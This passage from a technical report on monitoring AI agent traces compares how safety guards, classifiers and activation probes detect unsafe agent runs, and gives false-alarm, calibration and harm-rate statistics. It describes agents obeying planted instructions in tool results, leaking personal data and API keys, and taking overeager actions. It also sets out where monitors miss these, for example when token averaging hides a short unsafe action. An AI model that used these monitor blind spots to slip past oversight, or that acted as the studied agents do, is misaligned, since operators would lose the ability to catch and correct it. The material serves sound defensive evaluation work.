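The low detection rates might be specific to artificial faults, so other collections of traces are a useful check. Jiao and Anderson tested guards on six collections, including *TraceSafe* and *R-Judge*. OpenAgentSafety contains runs by five agents in real tool environments. For AgentDojo, the researchers ran two small models on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent followed an attacker's planted instruction.

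The table shows macro-F1. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the share of safe traces in each full collection, while the guards were scored only on held-out portions.

| Collection | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 66.3% | 32.2% | 32% |
| TraceSafe | 48.6% | 34.7% | 34% |
| ATBench | 38.9% | 36.8% | 33% |
| ASSEBench | 60.6% | 43.6% | 32% |
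| OpenAgentSafety | 35.9% | 38.2% | 37% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 44.9% | 45% |
| Mean | 52.2% | 38.4% | 36% |

On five of the six collections, Qwen3Guard scored within about four points of a detector that never flags anything. On *TraceSafe*, it caught fewer than 1% of the faulty traces, although every trace it flagged was faulty. Llama Guard did much better on *R-Judge*, so a chat guard can detect some unsafe agent behaviour in short records. On OpenAgentSafety, Llama Guard was no better than never flagging anything.

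The two studies' results agree well where they overlap. With the recall and specificity that Chen and colleagues measured, Llama Guard would have a macro-F1 of about 47% on Jiao and Anderson's mix of safe and faulty traces, close to the 48.6% in the table.

Some misses come from the threshold at which a guard labels a trace unsafe. Jiao and Anderson chose a new threshold for each guard on each collection, using other labelled traces from the same collection. This raised Llama Guard's mean from 52.2% to 60.9% and Qwen3Guard's from 38.4% to 54.4%. On *TraceSafe*, Qwen3Guard rose from 34.7% to 64.9% and overtook Llama Guard, which reached 60.0%. Qwen3Guard's scores therefore contained useful information about these traces that was almost entirely missing from its original labels.

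Changing the threshold didn't help on every benchmark. Qwen3Guard stayed at 44.9% on AgentDojo, and neither guard reached 50% on OpenAgentSafety. Developers would also need labelled traces from their own agent to set the threshold, and one that works for one agent may fail for another.

### Are these faults harmful?

One could argue that Llama Guard was right to label a trace with a missing type hint "safe", because the omission isn't harmful and Llama Guard has no category for badly documented tools.

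Two of the paper's examples support this objection. In one, the edit removes the filename "project_summary.txt" from the user's request, but the agent still creates a file with that name, so the trace counts as unsafe. In the other, the edit marks one optional parameter of a harmless file-reading tool as outdated, although the agent's call doesn't use that parameter. GPT-5 mini labelled both traces "safe", as many people would, but Chen and colleagues count both answers as errors.

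*TRACE*, Hong and colleagues' paper on compressing long traces, says that many tests of tool safety measure whether a call obeys explicit rules, and it favors looking for evidence of risks with real consequences. Seven of the 12 faults are mainly rule violations, and they account for 630 of the 1,080 faulty traces. Llama Guard flagged about 3% of those traces, almost the same as its rate on safe ones.

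Whether these seven faults are harmful depends on the tool. If the payment tool in the invoice run no longer specified a currency, the agent might pay 1,240 dollars instead of 1,240 pounds. Chen and colleagues give the example of a tool called `delete_user` whose description says it adds a user. An agent that trusted the description could delete someone's account. A missing data type on a tool that displays a text file would probably cause an error message at worst.

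The objection is much weaker for the five remaining faults, which are the two kinds of injection and the three leaks. Jiao and Anderson mention traces from the same collection in which an agent puts a user's diagnosis and prescription into a public post, or gives an access token to a tool that never asked for one. Few people would call these documentation problems. Llama Guard flagged an average of 28% of the traces with these five faults without the definitions, and 38% with them. Excluding the leaks of personal information, its average without the definitions was 10%.

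When the planted instruction in an injection trace is in a tool result, the trace ends there, before the agent can obey or ignore it. *TraceSafe* labels the trace unsafe on the grounds that a guard should intervene at that point. In the AgentDojo traces, a trace counts as safe if the agent reads such an instruction and ignores it. A guard meant to judge only the agent's conduct could reasonably pass some of the traces that *TraceSafe* counts as misses. Missing the API keys is still an error by that standard, because the agent had already put the key into the call.

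Meta also refers developers to a separate classifier for text that manipulates a model, so it may be unfair to expect Llama Guard to catch injections. How well this arrangement works depends heavily on the second classifier. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors of planted instructions. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables. PIGuard, the most consistent, caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless samples. Those samples were ordinary chat prompts, so the test doesn't show how often PIGuard would flag a harmless email or table.

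### Four causes of a miss

When a guard passes an unsafe trace, a developer can investigate by changing one thing in the input at a time. If the guard then flags the trace but still passes a safe trace with the same change, the change probably points to the cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Category | No category in the prompt covers the harm | Add a definition of it |
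| Structure | The evidence is a relation between fields, calls or schemas | State the same facts in plain sentences |
| Missing context | The guard's input lacks a fact that decides the case | Add the request, permission or system state |
| Language | The guard is weaker in the language of the trace | Translate the trace |

Llama Guard's misses on API keys and Granite Guardian's misses on injections in tool results were largely due to missing categories, since both guards caught most of these traces once they had definitions of those categories. A missing category can't fully explain the missed data leaks, because Llama Guard flagged only 1% of them even with a definition.

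**Structure** is the best candidate explanation for the remaining data leaks. A guard has to detect that a value from one tool's output reappears in a call to another tool, and determine that the second tool doesn't need it. Mozilla.ai's test included two customisable judge models, which had to decide whether an agent's call was proper, given the user's request and the tool list. FlowJudge had an F1 of 9% and GLIDER 38%.

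Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's F1 to 50%, but its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Agreement between runs was about 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In one case, FlowJudge wrote that a correct call met all three criteria, then marked it down for missing details. Neither of these two models had been trained for tool calls, so the result shows what happens when a judge is used outside its intended task, as a chat guard is on agent traces.

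**Missing context.** The traces with an invented value are the closest example in *TraceSafe*. Such a trace shows that the user never named the file, but not whether the user would have minded the agent's choice. With definitions, GPT-5 mini flagged only 22% of these traces, its lowest rate for any fault. The deletion command is a clearer case, because the folder's contents may not appear in the trace. A better guard wouldn't fix this kind of miss unless the developer also gave it more information.

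**Language.** Most of the evidence comes from chat, where Llama Guard 4 caught a much smaller share of unsafe answers in seven other languages than in English. Chen and colleagues don't report results by language, so it's unclear how large the gap would be on tool-calling traces. Traces can also mix languages, which chats seldom do. A user may write in Thai to an agent whose tool schemas are in English and whose search results are in Japanese, and the guard would have to compare all three.

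One miss can have several of these causes at once, and then no single change will reveal them. People may also disguise harmful text or actions to get past a guard, and a guard's results on accidental faults don't show how well it would catch such attempts.

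## False alarms and what a flag rate says about harm

In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 13.6% of the faulty traces and 2.5% of the safe ones. An agent in ordinary use probably produces far more safe traces than unsafe ones, so even with a 2.5% false alarm rate, most of the guard's flags could be wrong. If an operator reports that a guard flagged 3% of last month's traces, readers learn very little about how often the agent did harm.

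### Harmless work that looks harmful

Security testing sets off false alarms because testers and intruders run many of the same commands. An agent that checks whether its own company's servers accept default passwords has to try those passwords. Permission makes this acceptable, but it may be recorded in a contract that the guard never receives.

Harmful text can also enter a trace as a quotation. Suppose an agent sorting customer complaints opens an email containing a death threat. The guard may treat the threat, now in a tool result, as the agent's own words. A refusal can cause the same problem. If the agent replies, "I can't help you write a program that locks strangers' files and demands a ransom," its message repeats the harmful request almost word for word. Some guards therefore classify refusals separately. NVIDIA's prompt for one of its Nemotron guards, reproduced by Artificial Analysis,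 has the guard judge whether the reply is a refusal as well as whether it is harmful.

Ordinary code often contains words that sound alarming out of context. Programmers "kill" a process to stop it, call a process an "orphan" when its parent process has ended, and "inject" one component into another. A guard that reacts to such words without their context will flag routine maintenance.

A developer can write exceptions into the guard's policy. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard allows sensitive topics raised for education, news, fiction, prevention or defence. This should help with quotations, but it helps less with security testing, because the guard still can't determine whether the tester had permission.

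It isn't always clear whether an alarm is false. Cartagena and Teixeira applied their rules for forbidden actions to 3,887 agent runs with legitimate requests, and the rules fired in 147 of them (3.8%). In one run, the user asked only for a check of a logging setting. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model, looked up the setting and then requested the whole configuration, which triggered the rule against exposing secrets. This counts as a false alarm because no one was trying to steal anything, but many system administrators would want to know about it.

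### Published false alarm rates

Researchers mostly measure false alarms on single prompts. Two common test sets are XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words, and OR-Bench, which tests whether a system rejects harmless requests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) and *PGuard* (2026) both use OR-Bench. For agent runs, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of formal monitors, which check recorded traces against precisely defined rules.

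| Harmless material | Detector | False alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 ordinary prompts | Llama Guard | 1.4% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| 1,000 OR-Bench prompts | Llama Guard | 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | PGuard, depending on version | 6.1% to 15.4% | *PGuard* |
| XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | NExT-Guard | 17.4% | *PGuard* |
| XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | SIREN | 22.4% | *PGuard* |
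| Real user queries | PGuard, depending on version | 3.7% to 5.1% | *PGuard* |
| 3,887 legitimate agent runs | Rules for forbidden actions | 3.8% | Cartagena and Teixeira |
| Benign agent runs | Formal monitors | 29.3% | *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* |

PGuard's figures come from its developers. The rates also depend heavily on the guard's version and the material it checks. *TRACE*, the comparison of 18 guards, found that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe text far more often than it missed unsafe text, while Llama Guard 4 missed unsafe text more often than it flagged safe text. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate was more than three times as high on code and search-based answers as on ordinary English answers. Code and search results are closer to what an agent trace contains, and a false alarm at any step of a trace is enough to flag the whole run.

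*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were on safe traces, across four combinations of monitor and dataset. This share depends on both the monitor and how many unsafe traces the dataset contains.

### The same detector at two rates of harm

Suppose a detector with 13.6% recall and 97.5% specificity classifies 1,000 traces, of which 100 are unsafe. It catches about 14 of the unsafe traces (0.136 × 100) and wrongly flags about 22 of the 900 safe ones (0.025 × 900 = 22.5). If only 10 are unsafe, it catches one or two and wrongly flags about 25.

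| | 100 unsafe traces | 10 unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces flagged | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| Safe traces flagged | 22.5 | 24.8 |
| Flag rate | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 38% | 5% |
| Unsafe share of unflagged traces | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Unsafe traces are ten times rarer in the last column, but the flag rate falls only from 3.6% to 2.6%. With no unsafe traces at all, it would still be 2.5%. An operator who saw only the flag rate might conclude that the agent had become just slightly safer.

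The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a trace is safe. In the first case, 10% of all traces are unsafe, compared with 9% of unflagged traces.

In general, if r is recall, s is specificity and π is the share of traces that are unsafe, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

Because precision depends on π, the precision a developer measures on a test set may not hold in use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a precision of 99% and a false alarm rate of 9% for its own guard on a test of over-refusal. Together with the guard's recall of 97%, these figures imply that about nine in ten of the test prompts were unsafe. If only 1% of them were unsafe, the same guard's precision would be about 10%.

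The specificity of 97.5% is uncertain because it probably comes from two false alarms on only 81 safe traces. That result is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 8.6%, or between 6 and 77 false alarms on 900 safe traces.

### Moving the threshold

Whether a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common harm is. Suppose lowering the threshold raised the detector's recall from 13.6% to 40% and its false alarm rate from 2.5% to 15%. If 100 of 1,000 traces were unsafe, the detector would catch about 26 more of them and raise about 112 more false alarms, or roughly four for each extra catch. If only 10 were unsafe, it would raise about 47 more false alarms for each extra catch.

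Raising the threshold removes mostly false alarms only if they score lower than real ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports that the monitors' scores for false and real alarms overlap. The paper proposes training a separate model on traces already known to be safe, then using it to find more safe traces among the alarms. But the known safe traces are mostly ones the monitor accepted, and they may differ from the safe traces it flagged.

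A second check can also remove false alarms, as in Claude Code's auto mode, but it can discard real ones too. In a test on 1,000 synthetic examples of an agent sending data where it shouldn't, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full two-stage system missed 5.7%, according to gu-log (2026), a site that summarises Anthropic's figures.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

Llama Guard's score, the probability that its first token is "unsafe", is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of harm, so that 90% of the messages with a score of 0.9 are in fact unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked this for nine guards on 12 chat datasets. They sorted each guard's verdicts into M groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group, conf(Bₘ), with the share of correct verdicts, acc(Bₘ).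 The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where N is the total number of verdicts. A guard that was 95% confident in every verdict and right 75% of the time would have an error of 20%.

Llama Guard 3's error averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Most of its verdicts had a confidence above 90%. Its error on prompts ranged from 7.6% to 33.4% across datasets, so a correction that works for one kind of chat may not work for another, let alone for tool calls.

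A guard that is perfectly calibrated on its training data would overestimate the probability of harm where harm is rarer. About half of the prompts in the original Llama Guard's dataset were unsafe. With that balance, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is unsafe. If only 1% of messages in use are unsafe, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, assuming that the safe and unsafe messages each resemble those in the dataset.

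Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling as one remedy, dividing the logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. For responses, it worked better than contextual calibration, which estimates the guard's overall bias towards one label and subtracts it. Contextual calibration worked well for prompts and needs no labelled examples. Temperature scaling makes extreme scores less extreme without changing their order, so it can't help a guard that scores an unsafe trace below most safe ones.

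### Estimating the harm rate from the flag rate

An operator who knows a detector's recall and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate. Flags come from unsafe traces that the detector catches and safe traces that it wrongly flags, so the flag rate p is

p = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π) = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1)π.

Solving for π gives the corrected harm rate:

π = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

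Suppose the detector from the earlier example flags 36 of 1,000 traces. The numerator is 0.036 + 0.975 − 1 = 0.011, and the denominator is 0.136 + 0.975 − 1 = 0.111. The estimated harm rate is 0.011 / 0.111, or 9.9%, close to the true 10%.

This estimate is much less reliable than it looks because dividing by 0.111 multiplies any error in the numerator by nine. A difference of six flags could easily be due to chance, but the estimate would be 4.5% with 30 flags instead of 36, and 15.3% with 42. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If recall and specificity add up to 1, the detector flags safe and unsafe traces equally often, so the harm rate can't be calculated from its flags.

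Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimate:

Var(π) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · s(1 − s)/m₀ + π² · r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r + s − 1)².

Here n is the number of traces the detector classified, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe hand-labelled traces used to measure its specificity and recall. With n = 1,000, m₀ = 81 and m₁ = 1,080, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 40%. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 81 safe traces. A person who read 100 randomly chosen traces and found 10 unsafe would get a much narrower interval, about 5% to 17%, without any classifier.

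The correction works better with a stronger classifier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the denominator was 0.84 and the correction barely magnified errors. The study set an estimate to zero when the flag rate was below the false alarm rate, because the formula would have given a negative number. Even a fairly good classifier may not beat human labelling. Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, would give a more precise estimate than putting the same labelling effort into human evaluation alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

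When a detector flags nothing, the correction formula gives a harm rate of zero or less, whatever the recall, even if there were real problems. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

### When recall comes from other data

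The correction allows the harm rate to differ between the labelled traces and the new ones, but it assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. Recall will probably change if the kind of harm does, because the 13.6% recall is an average over faults that Llama Guard always caught and faults that it never caught.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 traces are unsafe, so the true harm rate is 10%. If all 100 leak personal information, Llama Guard flags all of them and about 22 safe traces. The formula, still using 13.6%, then estimates a harm rate of 88%. If all 100 leak internal data, Llama Guard flags only the 22 or so safe traces, and the estimate is slightly below zero.

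A test of Claude Code's auto mode shows how large the error can be. Anthropic reports a recall of 83% on real overeager actions and a specificity of 99.6% on ordinary tool calls. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same system on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. According to the counts in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unsafe actions (19%) and 22 of 111 safe ones (20%), for an overall flag rate of 19.4%. Correcting that rate with Anthropic's figures gives an estimate that 23% of the actions were unsafe, but the study labeled 56% of them unsafe.

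Claude Opus produced those labels with some human checking, so they are open to dispute. Some misses occurred because auto mode let certain file edits through without sending them to the classifier. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier still flagged safe ones about as often as unsafe ones.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

The cloud data company Snowflake published a review of this kind for its own agents in October 2026. Its detector looks mainly for users who direct an agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised activity. It reads a session's messages, tool calls and results in order and passes selected cases to a second stage, which judges them. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, including the original requests, evidence of authorisation and outcomes.

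| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 unresolved sessions turn out. The harmless sessions included defensive security reviews, permission checks, troubleshooting and code optimisation. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

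In a separate account of its detector, Snowflake describes a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from its own security testers. The detector at first found potentially risky activity for every tester. Once it took their authorised scope of work into account, it issued no alerts. That is the right outcome if every tester stayed within scope, but the absence of alerts doesn't show that they did.

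The review of 610 sessions measures precision but not recall, because the reviewers examined only sessions that the detector had flagged. The 21 confirmed cases could be nearly all of the misuse at Snowflake or a tiny fraction of it. Snowflake says that the results don't represent accuracy in production.

Snowflake separately describes a trial that came closer to testing recall. Three language models independently reviewed all of the roughly 12,000 traces from engineers, including those the detector had passed, and people examined cases where the models disagreed. The detector had flagged three engineers, and one case was real, in which an agent had stopped a process for every user of a cloud workspace. Snowflake doesn't say how many unsafe traces the extra review found among the unflagged ones, so recall remains unknown.

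### What to publish beside a flag rate

An evaluator should report the classifier's exact version, prompt, categories and threshold, and whether a flag applies to a message, a step or a whole trace. Artificial Analysis published the prompts and settings for every guard it compared, so others can repeat the test. The evaluator should also say which output counts as a flag. In the system Zhang and colleagues studied, a language model wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality gate did not use them and reported no failures.

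The most valuable addition is a hand-checked random sample of both flagged and unflagged traces. For example, reviewers might read all 36 flagged traces from the earlier example and find 14 unsafe, then read 100 of the 964 unflagged traces, chosen at random, and find 9 unsafe. Applying that 9% rate to all 964 unflagged traces gives about 87 missed unsafe traces, so the estimated harm rate is (14 + 87) / 1,000, or about 10%, and the detector's recall is about 14%. This calculation doesn't rely on a recall figure from someone else's data.

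Both estimates need intervals. Nine unsafe traces in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 5% to 16%, so the harm rate could be roughly 6% to 17% and recall 8% to 23%. Intervals can be even wider with few cases. In one batch reported by Zhang and colleagues, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, a recall of 22% with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%.

Human reviewers also miss defects. When two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed about eight conversations, and in seven of them one annotator had missed a real defect. An evaluator who relies on one reviewer will therefore probably underestimate the harm rate and overestimate the detector's recall.

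## Activation probes as an alternative to reading text

Jiao and Anderson's matched pairs showed that a guard's internal states can contain information that its label leaves out. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states, in the form of activation vectors, as input and returns a score without the model having to write anything.

### From activations to a score

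Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, uses the simplest form of the procedure. The developer runs the whole trace, including the system prompt, the tool schemas and the role of each message, once through a frozen language model, whose weights stay fixed. The developer then takes the activation vectors from one layer. Each token has one vector, so a trace of 13,200 tokens gives 13,200 vectors. In Qwen3-4B, each vector is 2,560 numbers long.

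Pooling reduces these to a single vector. The developer can average them all or keep only the last token's vector, as Jiao and Anderson did for the matched pairs. A logistic function then turns the pooled vector into a score between 0 and 1:

s(τ) = σ(u · x + c).

Here x is the pooled vector, with each number rescaled to show how far it lies from its average over the training traces. The weights u and the constant c come from training, and σ is again the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

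A real probe uses vectors of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with three. If x is (1.2, −0.5, 0.3), u is (0.8, 0.4, −1.0) and c is −0.2, the sum is 0.96 − 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.26, and the score is about 0.56.

Training uses logistic regression to find the u and c whose scores best fit a set of labelled traces, with a penalty on large weights. Jiao and Anderson tried every layer of Qwen3-4B on validation traces and got the best results from layer 22 of 36. Their probe has 5,121 trained parameters and took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning the whole model on the same traces. Some other probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

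A probe needs little computation once the activations exist. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much for a probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number in each layer's activation vector. With the paper's assumed 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion per token. For a trace of 13,200 tokens, the probe would need about 5 billion operations in total, fewer than the separate classifier needs for one token.

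An operator could therefore run many probes at once, perhaps one for each kind of harm. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 simplified probes alongside one model, which kept 97% to 98% of its usual throughput.

### The agent's own model or a separate one

These savings apply when the probe uses activations from the model that runs the agent, because that model computes them anyway. A developer who can reach the model only through an API can't read its activations, so the provider would have to run the probe. Each new version of the model produces different activations, so the probe has to be tested again and probably retrained.

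The alternative is to give the trace to a second model and probe that model's activations. TACIT does this and never reads the monitored agent's activations, so it can judge the traces in OpenAgentSafety, which come from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. But the second model has to process the whole trace, as a guard does, so TACIT saves only the time a guard takes to write its verdict. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, TACIT took 40 milliseconds per trace. AgentDoG, which writes two tokens, took 53 milliseconds, and Qwen3Guard, which writes about 13, took 215. A guard of the same size that stopped after one token would be nearly as fast as TACIT.

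A probe on a second model is still a text-level classifier in one sense, because the second model's activations depend only on the text it receives. If the trace doesn't record what a deleted folder held, the activations can't contain that fact. The probe can help only with the last premise of the argument for text labels, which is that the label reflects the text the model processed.

A probe on the agent's own model also misses facts outside the trace, but it can produce a score before the agent acts. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), for example, uses the vector at the last token before the agent starts writing a tool call. An application using such a score could stop the invoice payment before the agent finished writing the call.

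### TACIT on familiar and unfamiliar traces

Jiao and Anderson first trained TACIT on part of each of their six collections and tested it on the rest. On Qwen3-4B, the linear probe had a mean macro-F1 of 80.7%. A refined version, which selects the most informative numbers in each layer and combines them across layers, reached 86.2%. The best guard, AgentDoG, scored 62.3%.

Much of this lead probably comes from the training data. The guards ran as released, while TACIT had been trained on traces of the same six kinds. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same traces to write labels in the ordinary way, it scored about 84%, better than the linear probe and only two points below the refined version. Reading internal states thus matched ordinary fine-tuning with much less training compute, but the comparison is little evidence that it detects harms fine-tuning would miss.

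In a second test, Jiao and Anderson trained on five of the six collections and tested on the sixth, with each collection held out in turn. The table gives macro-F1 for TACIT on Qwen3-4B and for two guards. All columns except the first use the same traces.

| Collection | Refined, collection in training | Refined, collection left out | Linear probe, collection left out | AgentDoG | Llama Guard 3 |
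|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 91.7% | 64.8% |
| TraceSafe | 86.5% | 48.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 48.2% |
| ATBench | 94.5% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 39.8% |
| ASSEBench | 89.8% | 84.3% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 61.7% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 56.2% | 58.8% | 41.5% | 54.8% |
| Mean | 86.2% | 65.7% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 51.8% |

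The probe's lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 24 points to less than 5. Each collection has its own tools, methods of producing unsafe traces and labelling rules, and a probe trained on part of a collection can learn all of these. The smaller lead is more relevant to a developer with a new agent, because the agent comes with different tools and, at first, no labelled traces. If the developer later labels a few hundred of the agent's traces and trains a probe on them, the conditions will be closer to those of the first test.

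Even the smaller lead depends on the version. With Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen model, the linear probe scored 58.3%, below AgentDoG, and the refined version scored 63.5%. But the test slightly favors AgentDoG, whose training data came from the same process that produced *ATBench*. On the three collections that AgentDoG's developers used in their evaluation, the refined TACIT and AgentDoG both averaged 77.5%. On the other three, TACIT led by 9.2 points.

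The largest drop was on *TraceSafe*, where the refined version fell from 86.5% to 48.3%, almost exactly Llama Guard's score. The matched pairs, which also came from TraceSafe, showed that a model's internal states can distinguish some of the faults in that collection. But the probe largely missed these faults when it was trained on the other five collections, which had no examples of them. A poorly placed threshold may also explain some of the drop. In either case, an operator without labelled examples can make little use of the information in the activations.

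Comparisons on chat text have the same weakness. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (*Safety Beyond the Interface*, 2026) trained an MLP probe on Llama 3.1 8B and reported an F1 of 83.5% on the prompts in AEGIS 2.0, a set of conversations labelled for safety, compared with 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. But the probe was trained on AEGIS 2.0's training split, and they took Llama Guard 3's score from another paper. On BeaverTails, a similar dataset, the probe scored 82.7%, compared with 71.8% for Llama Guard 2 and 84.4% for WildGuard.

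### Probes in production at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the model's activations at every layer while the model is writing. The probe scores a conversation token by token, but each training label covers a whole conversation. If two conversations open with the same question and only one later turns to weapons chemistry, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless.

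The team dealt with this by giving most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so a harmful conversation can have a harmless beginning without counting as an error. They also averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens. If z_t is the probe's weighted sum at token t, before the logistic function, the smoothed value is

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M,

where M is 16. If one token has a value of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is −1.4 and the score about 0.2, so one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

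Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can hide both an odd word and a short unsafe action. A harmful passage of several sentences raises the scores of dozens of tokens, and therefore the average, but a single parameter might be what makes a tool call unsafe.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to a slower classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. The earlier version without a probe had needed about eight times as much computation. However, at equal false alarm rates on ordinary chat, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. One would expect this from a detector that responds partly to the subject of a conversation.

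Google has also put probes into its public Gemini products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid because such requests closely resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

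Probes that had trained only on short inputs did badly on long ones, and pooling is one reason. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that each score 6, and every other token scores −1. In a message of 100 tokens, the average is (120 − 80) / 100 = 0.4, and the probe flags it. In a trace of 13,200 tokens, the average is −0.99, and the probe doesn't. Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a maximum, in a design they call MultiMax:

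f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is token j's vector after a small neural network has processed it, and each vₕ is a learned set of weights that can respond to a different sign of harm. In the example, the maximum is 6 regardless of the input's length. Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because a longer trace has more harmless tokens that could score highly.

The other remedy, training on long inputs, raised training costs more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a better probe design solves the length problem, but that probes also need varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. Their study covers only what users send to the model. Neither company's paper tests whether a probe can detect an agent that exceeds its permissions, so the probes' success in production is evidence only about detecting harmful content.

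### Reading harm or reading refusal

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to represent internally, before it replies, whether it will refuse. A probe could score well by detecting this representation rather than harmfulness itself. Such a probe would add little, because it would mostly flag requests the model was about to refuse anyway.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 open models with 38 probes and similar detectors. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which comes after a few formatting tokens that are the same for every request.

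To separate harm from refusal, they used prompts on which two models disagreed, one refusing and the other answering. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which model A's probe separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and let π_BA be the same for model B. They then calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both probes gave the same judgment of each prompt, an AUROC of 0.7 for predicting A's refusals would mean 0.3 for B's, and Π would be 0. If each probe instead followed its own model's decisions, both AUROCs would be above 0.5 and Π would be positive. For Latent Guard, an earlier detector built on activations, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so the later reading followed each model's own decision much more closely.

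One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only immediately before the reply, reproducing the model's mistake in refusing.

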